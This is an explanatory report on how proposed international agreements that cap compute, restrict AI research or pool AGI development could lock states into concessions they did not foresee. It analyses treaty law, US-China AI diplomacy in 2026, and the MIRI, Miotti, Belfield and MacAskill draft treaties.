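# Unintended consequences of international agreements that allocate AI compute, capabilities or jurisdiction

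## What these agreements would divide, and how a treaty binds

An allocation agreement is an agreement between states on who may hold, use or govern a resource. States have made such agreements for fish stocks, river water, radio frequencies and nuclear weapons. In recent years researchers and campaigners have proposed them for artificial intelligence, and a few have drafted complete treaties. As of late November 2026, no binding allocation agreement is in force for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

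AI changes quickly and treaties change slowly, so governments might divide the field before anyone understands the consequences. A state could then discover that it had given away far more than it meant to, with no good way of getting it back. How serious this risk is depends first on what the states would be dividing and how tightly treaty law would bind them.

### Compute, capabilities and jurisdiction

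Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. An agreement could cap it, for example by barring each of two states from operating more than a million advanced chips. It could also divide a fixed world total by quota, with perhaps 60% going to one state and 40% to the other.

There are two common units. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic steps, and it measures the size of a single training run. An H100-equivalent measures a stock of hardware: it is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, brought out in 2022. Simple arithmetic connects them. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) in the number format usual for training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of that peak for 100 days, perform about

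10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is somewhat more than the 2 × 10^25 or so that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A cap on chips therefore limits training runs too, but loosely, since a patient developer can run the same chips for longer.

Even the choice of unit can change how much capacity each state gets. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent if only arithmetic speed is measured. But the H200 has much more memory, which is also faster, so it runs large models considerably faster. A state whose quota consisted of H200s would have more usable capacity than a neighbour with the same quota in H100s.

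An agreement that allocates capabilities sets who may build or use AI systems of a given power. For example, it could allow only one jointly run laboratory to train AI that can carry out AI research unaided, while everyone else may rent access to the result. There is no agreed way to measure a system's power, so drafters often use a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP or chips above which a rule applies. The threshold becomes a less accurate proxy for capability as developers learn to get more out of the same compute.

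An agreement on jurisdiction would divide authority by settling whose rules apply and whose inspectors may enter. Suppose a company from country A rents servers in country B. An agreement could put those servers under A's safety rules or B's, or give an international agency the right to enter the building and read the logs.

In practice, agreements allocate compute, capabilities and jurisdiction together. A cap on chips does little unless someone can count them, so a state that thinks it is negotiating only the size of the cap is usually also negotiating over inspectors, which it may turn out to care about more.

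### When a concession is unforeseen and locked in

A concession is unforeseen if a state's negotiators did not expect the size or nature of what it gave up by signing. Lock-in means that an arrangement has become very hard or impossible to change, even for parties that want to change it. The worry comes true in a particular case only if the negotiators did not expect the concession, it matters, and it is hard to undo.

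Suppose a middle-sized country accepts a limit of 10^25 FLOP on any training run within its borders. Its negotiators believe that only a handful of experimental models will ever need more, and that its firms can buy those abroad. Eight years later, its hospitals and factories depend on systems trained with far more compute than the limit allows, the foreign suppliers have raised their prices, and no one left in the country knows how to build such systems.

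Delegation instructions, impact assessments and parliamentary debates from the time of signing are the best evidence of whether negotiators expected a consequence. Complaints made years later are much weaker evidence, because a government that regrets a bargain has a strong incentive to claim surprise. Some cases are less clear, since negotiators may have known that AI could move fast without knowing how fast. A loss ten times larger than they planned for still counts as unforeseen, even if they expected that kind of loss. But if they considered that exact outcome, thought it unlikely and signed anyway, it was a risk they knowingly took.

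Whether the concession matters is easier to judge. A reasonable standard is whether the government would have refused the deal, or held out for different terms, if it had known what it was conceding. Every long-lived agreement produces small surprises, and these are not a reason to reject one.

An agreement can be hard to undo in law, in practice, or both. A country might have a clear right to leave on a year's notice but gain nothing from using it, because leaving would not bring back its engineers or create a chip industry. Another might be able to rebuild within months but have no lawful way out of the treaty.

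Two other kinds of loss should not be counted as unforeseen concessions, because counting them would make allocation agreements look riskier than they are. The first is a loss that a state knowingly accepted. If the country had forecast the lost industry and accepted it in return for, say, a guarantee that its larger neighbour would stay under the same limit, the loss is large and permanent, but nobody miscalculated. The second is a loss caused by cheating. If the neighbour secretly trains a system above the limit, the damage comes from a breach of the terms, and if the breach is material, the injured state may suspend or end the treaty. It lacks that remedy when the terms themselves turn out badly. But if the neighbour works around the limit lawfully, by moving to a new type of chip that the definition happens not to cover, the other party may well have made an unforeseen concession in the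 full sense.

### Changing and leaving a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the general rules for amending and ending treaties. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which is unwritten law based on states' consistent practice. Most of the Convention's rules on amendment and exit are defaults, which drafters can replace with a treaty's own clauses.

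Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. If there are only two parties, both must consent, and each usually has to get the new text approved at home in the same way as the old one. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A state that benefited from the original terms can decline to change them.

When a treaty has more than two parties, some of them can amend it among themselves, but this works badly for a cap on compute. Suppose four states have each accepted a cap on chips and three of them want to raise it. Under Article 40, the three must notify the fourth and let it take part in the negotiations, but they don't need its agreement. They can adopt an amendment that binds the three of them, while the old text still governs their relations with the fourth. This is workable for a treaty on tariffs, because a country can charge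 different partners different rates. But a country has only one total number of chips, so it can't use the higher cap while it still owes the fourth state the old one.

Article 41, which covers side agreements among some of the parties, does little to help. A side agreement that the treaty does not expressly permit is allowed only if the treaty does not prohibit it, it leaves the other parties' rights and obligations unchanged, and it does not defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. If three states agreed to exceed a cap that they had promised a fourth state to observe, their agreement would very likely fail this test. Each party to a compute cap can therefore in effect veto loosening it, unless the treaty sets a different rule for amendment.

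Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty either as the treaty itself provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the presumption under Article 56 is that a party may not leave. A party can rebut this by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, but it must still give at least twelve months' notice. For example, North Korea tried in 1997 to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

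Under Article 62, a party may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end a treaty or withdraw from it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the effect of the change is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to ...". A party cannot invoke the article to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change.

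In its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, showed how narrow this opening is. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989, under pressure from environmental protests at home, Hungary stopped work on its part. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme on its own territory, and in May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated. Its grounds included the collapse of the communist political order, the project's shrinking profitability, advances in ecological knowledge, and new environmental law.

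The Court rejected all of them, both individually and together. It held that the political conditions of 1977 were relevant to the treaty but not so closely tied to its purpose that they were an essential basis of the parties' consent. Profits might have fallen, but not enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge and law had not been completely unforeseen, and the treaty had clauses that let the parties take account of them. The Court read the negative, conditional wording of Article 62 as a sign that the plea should succeed "only in exceptional cases". The treaty also had no exit clause, so it remained in force even though both states had broken it.

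In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the fall of communism in both signatory countries was not enough to end a treaty, so it would be hard to escape an AI treaty on the ground that AI had moved faster than expected. The drafters would almost certainly write in the preamble that AI is advancing quickly, which would make it harder still by recording that they foresaw the change. If they also included a review clause, a court could reason, as the court did in 1997, that the parties had already provided for new developments. The argument does sometimes succeed. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's decision to suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there. But that court asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error, and a war that breaks up the treaty partner is a far more drastic change than a disappointing division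 of chips.

None of this physically prevents a state from abandoning a treaty. Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros, whatever the judgment meant for the treaty. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general compulsory jurisdiction, so a dispute over an AI treaty might never reach a judge. The law does expose a state that leaves to damages, retaliation and lost trust, which a small state will usually find harder to bear than a large one.

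### Where diplomacy stands

The nearest thing to a negotiation over frontier AI runs between the United States and China. So far it allocates nothing.

After President Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council published nearly the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI"; both texts appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though specialists use the term for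 AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects" the American wording.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In written comments to the news agency AFP, which appear in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu listed a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and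 would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing them with each other. Without a definition, a promise to report "incidents" could become an unforeseen concession, because a state would find out only later how much about its own laboratories it had promised to reveal.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

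Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", according to an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's reported words are more general. The understanding Bessent described resembles one that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, that humans and not AI should control the decision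 to use nuclear weapons.

Even on Bessent's account, this is a restraint on use that applies equally to both countries. It sets no chip quota for either, reserves no class of system for anyone, and provides for no data centre inspections. American export policy, which Washington sets alone, does affect China's share of the world's compute. Bessent said in the same interview that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times reported objections from two Chinese ministries. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* noted that Beijing's official summary of the Shenzhen meeting left out chip controls.

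The governments' own statements are another obstacle to an agreement that would cap AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes posts from before the September summit in which Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Some weeks earlier, he had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Bessent also argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

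The evidence on China is thinner, because the claim that Beijing wants to leave AI as it is comes from Trump. Xi himself said at the White House that the two countries have "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", which commits China to development and human control but does not address pace. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, has separately called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. That position on jurisdiction would be hard to reconcile with a division of authority between Washington and Beijing alone.

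Outside observers expect little more for now. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he saw some value in the talks as a way for each government to learn about the risks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

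## Draft treaties that would cap or ration compute

A draft treaty is good evidence of what a state would give up by signing, and it shows which terms the state could easily misjudge and which it could not later change. It is a poor guide to what would happen after signing, because none of these drafts has ever been in force and real negotiators would rewrite them.

### A global cap, 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest complete draft treaties. It draws partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. States would have to regulate AI systems that took more than 10^21 FLOP to train, and ban the development, possession and use of those that took more than 10^24. GPT-4, already on sale in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit to train, so signatories would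 have had to switch it off.

The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are faster. On a literal reading, a 16-bit training run would not count towards the limit, so a party could lawfully work around it.

A state signing this text would not know where the cap would end up. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but the draft has no voting rule. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, whose rules have not been written. The agency would then adjust the thresholds, and it could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. A government that had planned around 10^24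 FLOP would therefore probably face a lower limit later.

A party could withdraw from the treaty fairly easily. It would have to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests and give six months' notice, but nothing in the text would oblige it to hand over hardware. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so the first two states to ratify could be bound by its caps while all their rivals stayed outside.

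### What the MIRI draft would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a longer and stricter draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would do the daily work.

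The main limits are in Articles II, IV and V:

| Limit | What the draft requires | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in one training run | Advance report and approval | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model) | Ban | About ten weeks on 16 H100s |
| 10^24 FLOP in one training run | Ban | About two years on 16 H100s; a twentieth of GPT-4's total |
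| Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Location in a declared, monitored facility | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

This treaty, unlike Miotti's, would let states keep using the models they already had. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and about 30 of them with more than 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from May 2026. Developers have released many of these models for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them. But nobody could train a successor on the same scale, so signatories would be left with roughly the AI of the year in which the agreement began.

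The lowest threshold may matter most to smaller states. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours on H100s, which is within the budget of a university department. Before starting one, a developer would have to give the Technical Body supervised access to all its training code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person. It could use only techniques on an approved list. Either the United States or China could therefore stop a French laboratory from training a small model to translate legal documents. The Technical Body could exempt whole fields, such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either country could veto the exemption.

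Under Article V, each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Private owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Smaller clusters might have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely.

The definition of a cluster counts memory as well as arithmetic speed, which deals with the problem of the H200. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, and an H200 has 141, so ten H200s would exceed the limit. But as memory per chip grows, the limit will cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. A government that checked only how many of its present clusters were covered would underestimate the number covered a few years later.

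Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, chip fabrication and more efficient AI chips. States would also have to stop people from teaching or publishing any such research that the Technical Body classed as prohibited. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. In a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic could still serve their existing models but could not continue frontier research, and that penalties for individuals could plausibly include prison. He informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

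The restrictions on research are probably harder to undo than the cap on chips. A state can switch a data centre back on, but researchers who have spent ten years in other fields will not return at once, and nobody will have trained their replacements. The Technical Body could also change which research is restricted after states sign, so a state could not tell from the text how much of its science the treaty would restrict.

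### Who could change the terms

Under the default rules of treaty law, each party to a compute cap can in effect veto any loosening of it. Under the MIRI draft, states outside the Executive Council would not have that veto.

The Technical Body proposes ordinary threshold changes through its Director-General, and either the United States or China can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either country can block approval.

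The Council can amend the articles themselves by consensus alone. It must send the proposed text to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council members agree. Other states may recommend amendments, which the Council is free to ignore. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything.

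Tightening would therefore be much easier than loosening, at least at first. The Director-General could lower a threshold overnight but could rarely justify raising one under the emergency power. If the United States later concluded that the ban was too strict and China disagreed, the ban would stay. Scher and colleagues intend at least some of this lock-in, which they count as a strength because it makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds".

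Other countries would be in a worse position. If India joined, it would be bound by the limits in the text and, without a further vote in its parliament, by any others that the United States and China later agreed on. The Indian government therefore could not know before signing how much it was conceding. The Council can admit new members, and states with enough leverage might bargain for a seat, but MIRI describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

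The Council would also decide whether a state had violated the agreement. Its decisions need consensus, so on the most natural reading of the text, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, but no other party could.

The drafters chose this structure for speed, because the fewer states that must consent, the faster the coalition can respond to a field that changes every month. This is an advantage over a treaty that nobody can amend, but it depends on two rivals agreeing quickly, and it gives flexibility only to them.

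### Duration and withdrawal

The agreement has no end date, and its articles don't specify when the restrictions should loosen. The accompanying paper suggests some possible conditions but leaves the details open.

A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording follows older arms control treaties and leaves the judgement to the departing state. Unlike those treaties, the draft also requires the state, within the twelve months, either to move all its covered clusters abroad, into the control of someone the Council approves, or to make them permanently inoperable. The state must do the same with its equipment for making advanced chips, defined as the 28-nanometre generation or finer. That generation dates from about 2011, and the same equipment makes ordinary processors for phones and cars. On a plain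 reading, a state that left would lose much of its general chip industry along with its AI.

A state that withdrew would still face the draft's "Protective Actions", which range up to military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. They worry that one departure could set off a race, and that a state might join to build up a chip industry and then leave with it. They also describe harsher options they did not adopt, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

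So a party would have a clear legal right to leave but would end up with less computing power than if it had stayed. In practice, the obligation to ship data centres abroad on leaving would bind weak states more than strong ones, because nobody could easily force the United States or China to comply, and it is hard to imagine either doing so voluntarily.

### How the burden would fall

The same cap would set the leader back more than the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States might also lose its export controls. Under Article VI, the Technical Body would presume approval for sales of AI chips between parties, which would include China. The draft does not settle whether the United States could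 still refuse licences under its own law. China could therefore sign believing that the treaty ends American chip controls, while the United States signs believing that it can keep them.

China would face the opposite problem with chipmaking equipment. Sales between parties would need consensus in the Council, so the United States could keep blocking sales of the machines China most wants. The agreement would also restrict research into better fabrication. The draft leaves open whether catching up counts as an advance. If it does, China's chip industry might have to stay as far behind as it was at signing.

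The places that make the chips and the chipmaking machines would give up a great deal and have no seat on the Council. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to sell one to another party for making AI chips. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion". That would hit Taiwan hardest, because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI. Taiwan might not be a party, since China claims it, but the drafters suggest that it could declare itself bound, as it has done with the NPT.

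Although a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, the draft would penalise states that did not join. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Members would also presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits was aimed at superintelligence. An outside state that trained a model on a tenth of GPT-4's compute could therefore face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes, and members would have promised one another not to retaliate for these actions. A state deciding whether to join would have to compare membership with exposure to these measures, rather than with the freedom it has today.

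### The case for accepting the cost

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger justifies all this even if it is far from certain. They say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Governments already impose strict safeguards against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Extinction is also permanent, unlike the loss of a decade of technical progress. A halt that only cut the risk from 10% to 5% would save around 400 million lives in expectation.

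They want a long halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might end before the problem is solved. They would rather not restrict research, but they think that without restrictions, better algorithms would undo a cap on compute.

The argument is strong if its inputs are right, but it relies on forecasts of how likely catastrophe is without a halt and how much this particular halt would reduce the risk. If later evidence showed that the danger was much smaller, the parties would still be under the cap until the United States and China both agreed to lift it. The argument also supports a halt in general better than it supports this allocation of power, because a 10% chance of extinction is a reason to give up larger models but not in itself a reason to deny Brazil a vote on how long to do without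 them.

The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would also mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. A government could use centralised chips and lists of researchers to repress its own people, although the drafters think this less dangerous than leaving superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten individuals. They call their numbers guesses, say the definition of AI is possibly too broad, and think the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an introduction for general readers, adds that the institute's staff "aren't policy experts" and may have made foolish mistakes. The drafters also suggest introducing the agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures, so that governments could learn something before accepting any cap.

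The forecast about the use of existing models is the one most likely to mislead a signatory. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so the draft can let states keep them and concentrate on preventing new training. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were being used for, which is much harder than checking whether a new one is in training. Article VII requires a state to switch off hardware if the Technical Body cannot verify that it is doing only permitted work. A government that signed expecting its hospitals and firms to keep their AI services could therefore lose them even if nobody amended or broke the agreement.

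### Chips in return for membership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to ration chips by membership. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Compliant countries could buy as many as they liked.

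Belfield's outline has no articles on voting, amendment, duration or withdrawal, which would determine how hard it was to undo a bad agreement. But he says exclusion need not be permanent, since members could reassess a country that came into compliance. He would build the agreement in four phases: a registry of chips, audits of who holds them, security features in the chips themselves, and finally the refusal to supply non-participants. Governments would not have to commit to the last phase soon.

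The scheme needs only a few producers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would give up sales to countries that did not comply, and would have to regulate their own developers to the same standard. Importing countries would concede more authority, accepting an outside agency's judgement of their AI laws and, eventually, monitoring of their data centres. The security features could include one that disables a chip unless it regularly receives a certificate from an outside party, so a country would need that party's continuing permission to use hardware it owned.

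Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. He also expects complaints about hierarchy like those about the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Large buyers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the restrictions. China might see them as hostile, especially as Belfield thinks that American allies would more likely form the agency without China. He answers that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This argument has since weakened, because by November 2026 Chinese buyers could get the H200 under licence.

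The scheme depends on several forecasts. Belfield expects developers to keep needing more compute, and says that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that stopped being true. He also expects that countries will be unable to rely on stockpiled chips, because each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months. Finally, he expects production to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, since the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

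If the last of these proved wrong, the exporters would lose the most. They would have turned away customers and given them a reason to build or back rival suppliers, and refusing to sell would no longer put pressure on anyone. Importers could leave more easily than under the MIRI draft because they could buy elsewhere, but they would still have trouble with chips that needed foreign certificates until they replaced them.

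Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature, and that the window in which a few firms dominate chip production is already narrowing. He cites estimates that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Governments that signed a treaty now and relied on these mechanisms might not know until well into the 2030s whether they still had the leverage the treaty depended on.

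## Draft treaties that would pool AI development or share authority over it

Other drafts would let frontier development continue only inside one shared project. A state that joined would stop building frontier systems on its own in exchange for votes, shares or a promise of benefits. To judge the bargain, it would have to work out what its votes were worth, which is hard to do under the most detailed of these drafts.

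### MacAskill's joint project

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out a plan for an international project to build AGI, with a plain-English treaty as an appendix. MacAskill is a philosopher, and Forethought, which published the note, is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. By AGI, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but he wanted a design concrete enough for others to criticise.

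He took the structure from Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Any other country, including China, and very large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models.

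The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. MacAskill reserves another 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

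MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, despite its lead in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join. The footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second version of the same note, add that Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount if it supplied chip factories. Taiwan would then provide one of the project's most important inputs without a founder's say in how the project used it.

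Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. In the treaty text this is closer to a licensing rule, though MacAskill's summary calls it a ban. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. That threshold is about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4 and a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Reaching it would take about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days, so at first the rule would affect very few countries.

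But the organisation could change the threshold, and MacAskill lists neither that change nor the approval of individual training runs among the major decisions that need a larger majority. On a plain reading, the United States could use its 52% to lower the threshold for everyone, approve its own companies' runs and reject those of a Korean or Canadian rival. A country that joined because 10^27 FLOP was far beyond anything its firms were planning could see the threshold lowered to 10^25 a few years later and be unable to prevent it.

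Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, some of its profits and the right to trade in AI products. They would not get the right to buy frontier chips (defined as H100s or better), which the treaty text lists as a benefit for members. Their access to AI would therefore depend on an organisation that could withdraw it by finding them no longer in good standing. Countries in bad standing would lose all AI-related trade.

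### How the votes would count

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. MacAskill wants it to need allies for major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to win over at least five of the other eight founders.

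If all the equity votes, the first of those tests is also hard to pass. The United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points, and the other founders hold exactly 15 between them. All nine together would have 67%, just enough to pass. If any founder with more than a third of a percentage point refused, the rest would need votes from non-founders. A Canadian negotiator could reasonably conclude that Washington would need almost everyone's consent.

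That conclusion may be wrong, because MacAskill's appendix lets companies buy equity but gives them no votes. It makes vote share proportional to equity, but has no rule on whether companies' equity counts towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone.

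It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. MacAskill gives voting rights to countries, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which these countries need not have. The US share of the vote depends on both answers:

| Equity that the organisation counts | Total points | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
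| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% |

MacAskill does not give the last three percentages. They come from dividing 52 by the total that the organisation would count under each reading.

The United States would hold two thirds of the votes if 22 of the 100 points were not counted. It might start above that. Because the project would sell the 23% in stages, nobody would own those points on the first day, and the United States could hold 52 of 77 votes. Its share would then fall as other states bought in. If countries in good standing could vote, the US share would drop below two thirds once other states had bought slightly more than one point. If they could not, other states would have to buy more than eleven.

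Under MacAskill's plan, the founders' test would then be the only check left on the United States. The treaty text in his appendix omits that test and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Its list of major decisions is also longer and includes choosing the company that builds AGI, excluding a would-be member, judging whether an outside country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. If the organisation applied that text and counted only voting equity, the United States could amend the treaty by itself.

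MacAskill surely did not intend this, since he introduced the larger majority to put "meaningful constraints on US power". A sentence on how to count unvoted equity would fix the problem, and real negotiators would probably notice the gap. But the example shows how a signatory could read every percentage correctly and still misjudge its influence.

The United States could block an amendment under every method of counting votes, because the other members would never hold more than 48%. The text has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule a dissatisfied member would be presumed to have no right to leave. The arrangement is explicitly interim and sets a deadline for negotiating a definitive one.

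MacAskill also proposes physical checks. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights. Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the founders. These checks would restrain the United States more than a voting rule that it might ignore. But neither appears in the treaty text, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might well refuse the kill switches. He suggests instead that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Ansari also finds that international proposals of this kind all rely on mechanisms, such as enforcement built into hardware, that are not yet good enough for governments to depend on.

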